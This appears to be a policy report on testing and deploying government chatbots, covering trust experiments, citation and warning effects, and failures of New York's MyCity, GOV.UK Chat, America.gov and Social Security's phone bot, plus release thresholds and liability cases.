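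The experiment probably makes chatbots look better than they would in practice, because caseworkers didn't have to write their own prompts and experts had selected the best suggestions. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers got 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of the same questions in open-ended form. *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation that also covers a 14-week trial in daily work, reports that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

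Gosciak and colleagues studied caseworkers partly because they are trained and can stop a wrong answer before it reaches a client. Members of the public who use a chatbot directly have no caseworker to check the answers. They may also know less than caseworkers, in which case they have more to gain from correct answers but are less likely to notice wrong ones.

### A tool that officials liked

A trial in Colorado shows why an agency needs a control group that works at the same time and under the same conditions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Eight officials worked on old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and wrote 788 drafts. Reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

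All eight officials called the tool useful. Reviewers also compared drafts written by the model alone with the questionnaires the state had originally sent, and they preferred the model's version in 54% of comparisons and the original in 31%. Many agencies would have adopted the tool on that evidence.

But the officials did about as well without the tool. It saved them an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. Officials working unaided also beat the original questionnaires, by 56% to 26%, so without that group the improvement would have seemed to come from the tool. The officials in the trial may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching.

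The trial was small and tested a small model on an official's task, but an agency could easily make the same mistake with a public chatbot. If it rewrites its web pages while it builds the chatbot and then compares users' success with the year before, it can't tell whether the chatbot or the new pages made the difference.

### Following wrong advice

The Los Angeles caseworkers followed some wrong suggestions and ignored some correct ones because they couldn't tell them apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it didn't change significantly with its quality.

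People can learn to distrust a bad chatbot if they find out when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%.

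Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers found the two equally persuasive, so participants had not learned which to trust.

Users of a government chatbot are mostly in the second situation, because nobody tells them after each answer whether it was right. A regular user could easily come to trust the chatbot because nothing has gone wrong yet.

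The figures are probably higher than they would be for a government service, because the model was instructed to argue for a position and the questions were so hard that students in an earlier test got only 47% right when choosing between two options. But participants trusted language models more than human advisers (83% against 65%), and a conversation with the model persuaded them more than its answer alone. A chat format may therefore make people more likely to believe a wrong answer that they would have doubted on a page.

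### Source links

GOV.UK Chat's main protection against wrong answers is that users can check the answers by following the links. Experiments suggest that links help people who follow them, but that few people do.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. When the model gave sources, people relied more on its correct answers and less on its incorrect ones. When it gave an explanation instead, they relied more on both. Having a government chatbot explain its reasoning to make it more trustworthy could therefore lead people to rely more on its incorrect answers.

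Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 students used the references in nine commercial chatbots. The highest click rate for any chatbot was about 12%. The researchers had asked the students to evaluate the answers' accuracy, so ordinary users might click less. But the questions were about things like autumn leaves, and someone with a tax bill has more reason to check.

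Links can also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without. This is harmless when the answer is correct, but a link may also lead people to trust a wrong answer that the linked page doesn't support. An agency can measure this by planting errors in a test version and counting how many people open the link, how many then notice the error, and how many change their minds.

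### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to add and seems to be among the least effective. Of the measures Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false statements still influenced them just as much.

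BIT's trial also suggests that warnings do little to reduce trust. Among people whose chatbot told them about the risks of AI, 59% agreed that AI is trustworthy. The share was the same among people who used an otherwise similar chatbot without the warning, and 46% among people who had no chatbot. Moving the warning may not help much either. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found no significant difference between positions.

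A warning that did work could also lead people to reject correct answers. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten and a warning makes people reject its answers indiscriminately, they will discard nine correct answers for every wrong one. Gosciak and colleagues raise this concern about caseworkers, who already ignored too much good advice.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more errors after reading about where an AI system tends to fail. A chatbot answering questions about the Winter Fuel Payment might replace "check this answer" with "this depends on your total income, including rent and interest", so that the user knows what to check. The evidence for such warnings is still thin, and few studies have looked at chatbots run by organisations, so an agency would need to test its own wording on its own users.

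### Who does worse

A chatbot can help people on average and still make one group worse off. The published experiments provide little evidence about disabled people, people with low literacy or people using a second language, even though these groups may depend most on public services.

The available evidence on language covers the quality of answers, not what people did with them. In the first trial of Canada's AI Answers, 8.4% of questions came in 19 languages other than English and French, and the Government of Canada (2025) reported that answers to these were less accurate. Even a perfectly translated answer may send the user to an English page or form, so a trial should follow people to the end of the task.

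There are reasons for concern about people with low literacy or disabilities, but no good measurements. A person who finds reading hard may stop at the first line. Someone using a screen reader hears the text in order and may never reach a condition at the end of a long reply. The *LexPilot* result suggests that people who don't know the rules will also leave out more of the facts, so the answers they get may be worse to begin with. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems were the best at resisting a model's persuasion, which leaves others more exposed to it.

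Chatbots might also narrow some gaps between people. In Colorado, two of the eight officials said that the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without the tool well below their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used it. A short, plain answer could similarly help a member of the public who struggles with a long page of guidance.

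Only a trial that recruits enough people from each group can settle which effect is larger. If one participant in ten has low literacy, a trial with 1,000 people in each arm has only about 100 such participants per arm, and the margin of error on the chatbot's effect for that group is around 14 percentage points. The agency would have to recruit several hundred more people with low literacy, probably not through an online panel, which misses many of the people who find websites hardest to use.

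## Failures and outside checks after launch

Few agencies have run experiments on what people do with a chatbot's answers. Outsiders found many of the known faults after launch, including problems with New York City's chatbot for business owners, GOV.UK Chat, America.gov and the US Social Security Administration's telephone bot. Fairly cheap tests would probably have caught most of these problems earlier. The reports don't establish how often the services went wrong, because hardly anyone also counted the right answers.

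### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams presented the MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023, though the city's auditors date its launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses. Adams said limiting it to those pages would give people "the accurate and correct information" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). But a chatbot that searches only official pages can still give a wrong answer, as GOV.UK Chat did about tax on the gift of a house.

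The city offered little evidence at the event. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, asked the chatbot how to start a restaurant, and a restaurant owner said she used it every day. The city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, said the team had "used the business community to make sure that it was right". Business owners can tell whether an answer is clear, but they are poorly placed to check whether it is legally correct, since they would use the chatbot when they don't know the law.

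Auditors later asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation how it had tested the chatbot. The office gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail to show whether testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

In March 2024 two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published their own test of New York City's chatbot. The chatbot told them that a business could take its workers' tips and refuse cash, both illegal in New York. It told them that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare cases (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*). It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Quartz asked the same question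 about tenants on rental assistance and got the opposite, correct answer.

Earlier that month, Kim had told a panel that the city must not lose people's trust "even one time". A co-founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the chatbot, told the same panel to "expect some bumps". Neither remark sets a standard that the chatbot could be tested against.

#### How the city responded

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city left the chatbot on its official website. Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest in its early days. A spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given "thousands of people" accurate answers, but the statement didn't include the number of inaccurate ones.

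Officials also strengthened the disclaimer, calling the chatbot a beta product and telling people not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

The city had reason to keep the chatbot online, since most answers may have been useful and engineers can learn from real questions. But it could have replaced answers on wages, tips and housing with links until it had retested those topics. The city later appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

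By the time of a city council hearing in September 2024, 19,000 people had used the chatbot, according to citymeetings.nyc, a guide to the city's public meetings. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said there that the chatbot had still given inaccurate answers to basic business questions the week before. Fraser replied that the city had moved the chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, that summer.

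Fraser also said that his team had looked for every time someone asked one of the questions in the press reports, and that apart from the reported cases there were "very few", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). This was the right kind of check, but "very few" could mean that few people got a wrong answer or that few people asked the question. If only five people asked about tips and all five got the wrong answer, the chatbot was wrong every time on that topic. If the team searched only for the reporters' exact words, it would also have missed people who phrased the questions differently.

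*AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) records that the city was collecting data on accuracy by then. In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general.

#### Two ways to count the same answers

The Office of Technology and Innovation put the chatbot's accuracy at 95% to 99% in its reply to the December 2025 audit. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got 84.8% to 92.7%. The office and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback.

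| | City's figure | Auditors' figure | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95–99% | 84.8–92.7% in August 2025 | The city divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded", and the auditors by the number of questions people asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The city divided by all responses, and the auditors by the number of people who gave a rating |

If the unrecorded questions were ones the chatbot failed to answer, the city reported accuracy only for the questions it did answer. The Government Digital Service's 90% figure may have the same limitation. The city also left out answers that its own reviewers marked as having "room for improvement".

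The city's and the auditors' feedback figures probably come from the same 50 clicks, and neither is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy. People asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them thumbs down. The city's figure, about 2.3%, is the share of all questions that got a thumbs down, so it counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. The auditors' figure, 71%, is the share of ratings that were thumbs down. Only about 3% of questions were rated, and annoyed people may be more likely to click.

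The auditors also asked the chatbot questions themselves. When they asked where a restaurant could put its trash, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered a more clearly worded version. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

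The city's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent answers. Reviewers may have missed them because one person rarely asks the same question twice, which leaves little to compare in ordinary conversations. An agency has to repeat questions deliberately to find this fault.

The technology office rejected the auditors' advice to do red teaming, saying it already did. In its full reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the office also objected to "isolated examples without proportional context". The objection has some merit, since the auditors acknowledge that their own test results can't be projected to all answers. The city's own analysts had found that the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, but nothing indicates that those 48 were a random sample.

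The two sides could argue more precisely about speed because city policy sets numerical limits for it. Public-facing applications must pass a performance test before deployment, with limits such as an average page response of under three seconds. The sides disagreed about which limit applied. The audit cites no such limit for accuracy.

#### Why the city closed it

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor on 1 January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference on the city's budget gap on 28 January, Vice reports. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. It stayed online for about 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

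Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at "around half a million dollars". Entrepreneur, citing ABC, reported that the city spent nearly $600,000 on building its foundations. The cost of running it is unclear, so the total may have been higher.

The city seems never to have published results from a pre-launch test. The public learned the chatbot's later accuracy rates through the audit, but not the questions or grades behind them. The chatbot closed because a new mayor needed savings and had read bad press about it, not because its accuracy had fallen below a limit.

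### The tax charity's test of GOV.UK Chat

Pilots had provided far more evidence about GOV.UK Chat, but the official 90% figure covers all topics. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group looked only at tax in May 2026, the month the government announced the chatbot. The group's questions covered common subjects, including who must file a tax return and who is exempt from new rules on digital tax records.

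Besides the wrong answer about the gift of a house and the misleading one about the heating payment, LITRG published a good answer from the chatbot. LITRG had asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income alone requires a return only above £10,000, mentioned that other circumstances could matter, and described how the tax authority might collect the tax without a return. So the chatbot could sometimes explain the kind of conditions that its heating payment answer played down.

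LITRG suspected that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it didn't publish the number of questions or right answers, so readers can't judge how strong its evidence was. If 14 of 20 answers had been right, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 48% to 85%, which would be fair evidence of a rate below 90% on questions like these. If 16 had been right, the interval would run from 58% to 92%, so a rate of 90% would still be plausible.

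Even with a count, the result would depend on how LITRG chose its questions. Its advisers know where taxpayers get confused, and they may have picked harder questions than most people ask. That makes their test a poor estimate of average accuracy on tax but a good way to find serious errors. The advisers could also recognise when an answer left out a condition, which most users can't.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) could have asked for this help during the seven weeks before the announcement, when the chatbot was live with only a few thousand users. Advice charities for tax, housing, immigration and disability could each have tried a few dozen questions, and GDS could have checked its logs to find the cause of each error.

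LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers, which is sensible because someone in a dispute with the tax authority may need to prove what the chatbot told them. But it also leaves users to keep the evidence themselves.

### America.gov's changing answers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides offices and technology to federal agencies, runs America.gov. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site's chatbot uses two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Oberoi reports that people can type or speak questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and can upload PDFs.

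The government doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure, a pilot result or an account of any test from before the launch. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the GSA did not immediately respond to Lotz's question about the chatbot's guardrails.

On the first day, reporters found that the chatbot contradicted the president on several subjects, including the 2020 election, climate change and term limits (Weissert 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Its answers on the election were accurate. But the site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Stan.

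The chatbot's refusals were inconsistent. At about 9:15 the next morning, it refused to tell Lotz who won the 2020 election, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By late afternoon, it was answering Lotz again. The Straits Times reported that the chatbot also continued to contradict the president's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

#### Possible causes

Someone may have changed the hidden instructions, perhaps more than once. But David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several harmless explanations. The question may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as political that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle it differently. According to the site, it may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours, so two people could get answers produced at different times.

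Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause. She said guardrails could also be making the output "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants".

An official chatbot can reasonably decline to comment on politics, and GOV.UK Chat has a rule against political rhetoric. But who won an election is a matter of official record. If the government wanted the chatbot to refuse questions about election results, it could have set and published that rule before launch and tested whether the chatbot followed it consistently.

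#### What a silent change does to earlier evidence

Test results describe the version tested. Suppose an agency finds that 90% of a chatbot's answers are accurate, then changes an instruction that can affect only 5% of questions. Even if every affected answer becomes wrong, accuracy will still be at least 85%. The agency can keep relying on most of its evidence and retest only the affected topics.

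Outsiders can't use the old score to calculate a minimum for the new one unless they know what changed. A new rule against political answers might block only questions about elections, or it might also block questions about voter registration, vaccines and immigration.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a chatbot has changed at all. If it randomly refuses a borderline question 30% of the time, and two people each ask once, there is a 42% chance that one will get an answer and the other will be refused. Asking 20 times on each of two days would be much more informative. If the chatbot refused none of the requests on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But if the system stores and reuses answers, 20 requests in ten minutes might all return the same reply and count as only one, so testers would have to spread their questions over many hours.

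Because the chatbot uses two models, an overall accuracy of 90% could mean 95% from one and 85% from the other, and users may have no way of knowing which one wrote their answer. The GSA should test each model separately, and test again if it changes how questions are divided between them.

There seems to be no later test with a published count and grading standard. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas said initial analyses found the answers "generally" evidence-based, but it was describing the first day. Gounder's health questions are almost as old. The president's order gave the Office of Management and Budget 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their larger online services, so the site may soon handle applications without any public record of how well it answers questions.

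### Social Security's telephone bot

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to about 74 million Americans, many of them elderly or disabled. In 2025 it put an AI bot on its telephone line. Callers describe canned replies, so the bot may choose from stored answers instead of writing new ones as GOV.UK Chat does. The case is still useful because former officials say the agency knew the tool needed more work.

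Marcela Escobar-Alava, the Social Security Administration's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on a similar chatbot but wanted to clean up the policy and regulation data behind it first (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*). She said that getting "consistent and accurate answers" would take more time. She believes the next administration released the bot first and planned to fix it later.

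John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called to ask how his son could avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot gave him generic answers to questions he hadn't asked, and pressing keys had no effect. He reached a human only after the bot seemed to malfunction. Other callers have left poor reviews on the agency's Facebook page.

This evidence is fairly weak. Escobar-Alava served the previous administration and may be inclined to criticise the new one. She and another former official also relied partly on what colleagues told them about the release. McGing is one caller, with an unusual question. But the agency could have answered the criticism with test results, and its spokespeople didn't reply to KFF Health News.

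In July the agency said that the bot handled nearly 41% of calls. Some of those callers may not have got what they needed, and some may have given up. The agency also redesigned its statistics page to put more emphasis on automated calls and less on waiting times. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, called the waiting times "discouraging" and suggested that they might put people off calling. Senator Elizabeth Warren later said Bisignano had agreed to allow an audit of the agency's customer service data.

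The old telephone service was also poor, with most callers waiting two hours for an answer, according to its earlier statistics. A bot that quickly settled simple requests could help everyone, including those who still need a person, but only if callers with difficult questions can get past it. People who use a chatbot on a website can ring someone to check its answer, but a bot on the telephone line can stop them from reaching that person.

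### Which earlier tests would have caught the faults

| What went wrong | Test that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| MyCity's chatbot told businesses that they could take tips and refuse cash | Common legal questions, with reference answers from lawyers |
| It gave different answers to the same question | Asking every test question several times |
| It failed on questions in broken English | Rewriting test questions with the grammar and spelling that real users use |
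| GOV.UK Chat wrongly ruled out tax on a house given to a sister | A separate set of tax questions, graded by tax specialists |
| It put a confident "no" before the condition on the heating payment | A user test that asks people what they would do after reading the answer |
| America.gov answered and refused the same question about the election | Repeated political questions on both models, checked against a written rule |
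| Social Security's bot gave generic replies to a specific question | Trial calls with unusual questions, counting how many callers solved their problem or reached a person |

Most of these tests would need a few specialists and a few days. Repeating a question takes very little effort. If a chatbot gets a question wrong half the time, a tester who asks once has a 50% chance of missing the fault. Asking five times reduces that chance to about 3%.

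It is fairer to judge testing by the questions a careful team would have included without knowing the faults, since the right test is easy to name in hindsight. Such a team would clearly have asked about tips, cash and the minimum wage, because any café owner might. It would also have asked about the 2020 election, which reporters were certain to raise with a chatbot launched by this president. It could easily have missed the exact question about restaurant trash, but repeating almost any large set of questions would probably have exposed the same inconsistency.

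Knowing about a fault doesn't always stop a release. Social Security's former officials say they had already found theirs.

### What case reports can't tell us

A published error shows that a chatbot can make that error, but not how often it does. If each of the 19,000 people who had used MyCity's chatbot by September 2024 had asked two questions, and 99% of the answers were right, about 380 would have been wrong. Reporters would need only a few wrong answers for a story, and they could find the same few if the chatbot were right only 70% of the time.

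Reporters and campaigners look for questions that may produce a striking mistake, and they rarely report correct answers to routine questions, such as the fee for a passport. Much of the early coverage of America.gov concerned elections, but the site's main purpose is to help people with benefits, forms and deadlines. A chatbot could answer election questions badly and still do well on these routine ones.

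Case reports are also more likely to cover errors that outsiders can recognise. A reporter can check whether the law lets a boss take tips, but it takes more knowledge to notice that an otherwise correct paragraph about benefits leaves out an exception for carers. Errors in less common languages may get even less attention. Little bad press may therefore mean either that a chatbot has few faults or that few skilled people have tested it.

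Publicity can also distort later evidence. After the first story about MyCity, readers tried the chatbot with their own questions, some of them absurd. An accuracy rate from those weeks would partly measure how accurately it answered questions meant to make it fail.

Most of the errors reported here also came from testers who did not intend to act on the answers. The reports therefore contain little evidence of how many businesses took tips illegally or how many taxpayers missed a bill. People the chatbot misled might not know it, or might not want to admit publicly that they had broken the law.

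Outside testers could make their reports much more informative with little extra work by writing down their questions before they start, asking each one several times, and publishing every answer with its date. Even 50 questions would give a rough accuracy rate for that list, and another group could repeat the test after an update. Agencies can do more because they hold the logs. New York's technology office was right that a few examples lack context, but it could have supplied that context by publishing a random sample of questions with personal details removed, along with the chatbot's answers and its own grades for them.

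## How good is good enough

There is no agreed standard for releasing a government chatbot. Some people want a minimum accuracy score, while others want proof that the chatbot beats the helpline. Mayor Adams thought New York could release its chatbot early and fix it in use, but his critics wanted proof and oversight first. An agency could also write an assurance case, which sets out its whole argument for release and the conditions under which that argument would fail.

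### A fixed accuracy threshold

A fixed threshold is easy to understand, and an agency that publishes one in advance can't easily change it after a bad result. But people disagree about the number. An academic in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) spoke of a threshold of 70, 80 or 90 per cent for AI that helps Canadians with tax. A chatbot that is 70 per cent accurate gives three times as many wrong answers as one that is 90 per cent accurate.

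An agency can derive a threshold from what right and wrong answers do to people. Suppose the people who ask would otherwise get no answer at all. On average, the chatbot helps them if:

accuracy > harm of a wrong answer ÷ (harm of a wrong answer + benefit of a right answer)

| Harm of a wrong answer, compared with the benefit of a right one | Accuracy needed to do more good than harm |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
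| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

A 90% threshold makes sense if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. That threshold is probably too strict for questions about library opening hours and much too lenient for questions about tax on the gift of a house. The score also depends on the grading standard, since the same answers could score 80% in Britain and 95% in Canada. An agency can often reach its threshold by making the chatbot refuse hard questions.

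Supporters of thresholds can answer most of this criticism by setting separate thresholds for each major topic, for the answer rate and for severe errors. But the agency still has to justify each threshold, which requires knowing how people would fare without the chatbot.

### What people would get without the chatbot

Ian Murray, then Britain's minister for digital government, told The Times before the launch that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. He may be right, but the Government Digital Service gives no accuracy rate for human advisers in its account of the pilots.

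Canada has published such rates for its tax agency, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA). According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors called the agency's contact centres 167 times between February and May 2025 and asked up to five general questions per call. They also scored 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each of three areas. Some of the recorded callers asked general questions, and others asked about their own accounts.

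| | Individual tax | Benefits | Business tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' calls: accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Auditors' calls: complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Real callers' general questions: accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Real callers' account questions: accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The Canada Revenue Agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) that the 17% came from only 50 calls. If each call counts as one result, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which is low even at the upper end. The auditors' questions may have been harder than most callers' questions. The results from the recordings look better, but the recordings contain few general questions. The 50% for individual tax, for example, may be four right answers out of eight.

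The agency's own monitoring, based on more than 100,000 recordings a year, put accuracy at 92%. But about 80% of its calls concern the caller's own account, which a chatbot without access to personal records can't discuss. A fair comparison with such a chatbot would use only general questions, which human agents seem to answer less accurately.

#### Charlie and other chatbots

The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six questions, two from each area. Charlie was then a rule-based system that didn't write new answers. It got two right, and other publicly available AI tools got five.

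Charlie answered 33% of its six questions correctly. Agents averaged about 42% across the three areas, so Charlie did slightly worse on a similar mix of questions. Auditor General Karen Hogan said that Charlie's 33% was "a little more accurate" than asking an agent about personal taxes, according to The Canadian Press' *Get bad advice from the Canada Revenue Agency?* (2025), but only two of Charlie's questions concerned personal taxes. Six questions are also too few to rank Charlie against the agents. The 95% interval for Charlie's accuracy runs from 10% to 70%, and the interval for the other AI tools runs from 44% to 97%.

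The agency upgraded Charlie to generative AI in November 2025. Before release, it put the new version's accuracy at about 90%, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). Neither this figure nor the 96.7% that the Government of Canada reports for AI Answers can be compared directly with the agents' 17%, because the questions and the graders were different. The auditors could make a fair comparison by asking both agents and chatbots the same few hundred questions.

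GDS's claim that GOV.UK Chat beats consumer assistants is also hard to check, because GDS doesn't name the assistants or give their scores. Results for consumer assistants vary a lot. The public AI tools got five of the auditors' six questions right, while ChatGPT scored about 56% in the AI Answers team's test. Companies update their assistants often, so GDS would have to repeat its comparison to keep the claim current.

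#### Comparing services instead of answers

Public Sector Network objects that comparing a chatbot's answer with a person's leaves out most of what a helpline does. An adviser can ask for missing facts, look up the caller's record or pass the call to a specialist.

For example, The Times reported a question to GOV.UK Chat about someone whose income would rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot replied that they would still be eligible for tax-free childcare because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level. But people lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000. This person would be exactly at the limit, so a good adviser would have asked about other income, because even a little bank interest might end their eligibility.

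The Canadian audit suggests that real helplines often fall short of this ideal, since agents in every area gave complete answers to no more than a third of the auditors' questions. An agency should therefore measure its own helpline instead of assuming its advisers are good or bad. The best comparison would be a randomised experiment with the helpline as one option.

Beating the existing service may be too low a standard. A chatbot that answered 30% of individual tax questions correctly would beat the Canada Revenue Agency's agents in the auditors' test, but no one should release it. If the helpline is that bad, the agency needs to fix it as well.

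### The cost of waiting

People who can't get through to a helpline have the most to lose from a delay in deploying a chatbot. In the year to March 2025, the CRA received more than 32 million calls, and its agents answered about 10 million. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average. The system sent another 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent.

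The agency then added about 1,250 staff. The share of individual callers who reached someone rose from 35% to more than 80%, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026). The table shows what this might mean for 100 people with a general question about benefits, if agents are right 56% of the time, as they were in the auditors' calls. It compares the agents with a hypothetical chatbot that answers every question and is right 70% of the time.

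| | Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline that reaches 35% of callers | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| Helpline that reaches 80% of callers | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Chatbot | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Compared with the overloaded helpline, the chatbot gives 50 more people an accurate answer and 15 more an inaccurate one. This is a net benefit unless an inaccurate answer does more than about three times as much harm as an accurate one does good. Compared with the better-staffed helpline, the chatbot gives fewer people an inaccurate answer, but only 25 more an accurate one. These figures are rough because the shares of callers reached cover all kinds of calls and the agency has since retrained staff.

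The comparison shows that delay does harm, and that an agency can reduce the harm by hiring people. An agency that says it must release its chatbot now because nobody can get through by phone should explain why it can't answer more calls.

A chatbot might also shorten the queue for people who don't use it. Internal government research suggested that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of routine enquiries, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). This is an estimate, and GDS hasn't published a measured fall in calls. People without a smartphone would benefit only from the shorter queue, because the chatbot launched in an app.

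### Releasing early and improving in use

Adams defended New York's chatbot after reporters found it giving illegal advice. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said, and he described people who would withdraw it as "fearful". Offenhartz reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible" and said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight.

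Adams was right that some faults appear only in use. Canada's AI Answers team learned from its trials that some people never saw the chatbot's clarifying questions. The Government Digital Service also wanted to release its chatbot "as soon as possible" and improve it from feedback, although it had already run two large pilots.

But learning from users works only if someone notices the errors, and the people harmed may not be users. New York's chatbot falsely suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. A worker fired because of that answer would never have seen it, so they couldn't have reported it or followed a link to check it.

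Early release is easier to defend when few people have access, experts read a random sample of the answers, and the agency can contact anyone it has misled. New York opened its chatbot to every business owner in the city, and let it keep answering questions about wages and housing after learning that it had given wrong answers about both. Stoyanovich's criticism seems fair for New York, but it would be too harsh for a pilot with 1,000 volunteers.

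At the panel where he warned against losing people's trust, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned a chatbot that had misled an Air Canada customer and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The City. But a government is less likely than an airline to have to pay for such a mistake.

### Who bears the loss from a wrong answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

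In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

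The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and it doesn't settle what a disclaimer would have changed. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal also based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and a person asking a tax authority about the law isn't its customer in that sense.

#### The American rule

In the United States, people who rely on wrong official advice about federal benefits usually bear the loss. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension that he could lose by earning too much. He asked a Navy employee specialist how much he could earn. The specialist gave him the old rule, which Congress had changed in 1982, and an official form that was also out of date. Richmond took extra work as a school bus driver, went over the limit and lost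 six months of benefits, worth $3,993.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. Under the Constitution, the government can pay out only money that Congress has authorised, so an official's mistake can't create a right to a payment that the law forbids. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in other kinds of case, but noted that it had reversed every such finding it had reviewed.

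A RAG chatbot that retrieves an old page could put someone in a position much like Richmond's. That person would have the government's own words in writing and would probably still lose the case.

The Court also adopted its rule because it feared that liability might lead agencies to cut back on the free information they give the public. Similarly, an agency that had to pay for every error its chatbot made might never release one.

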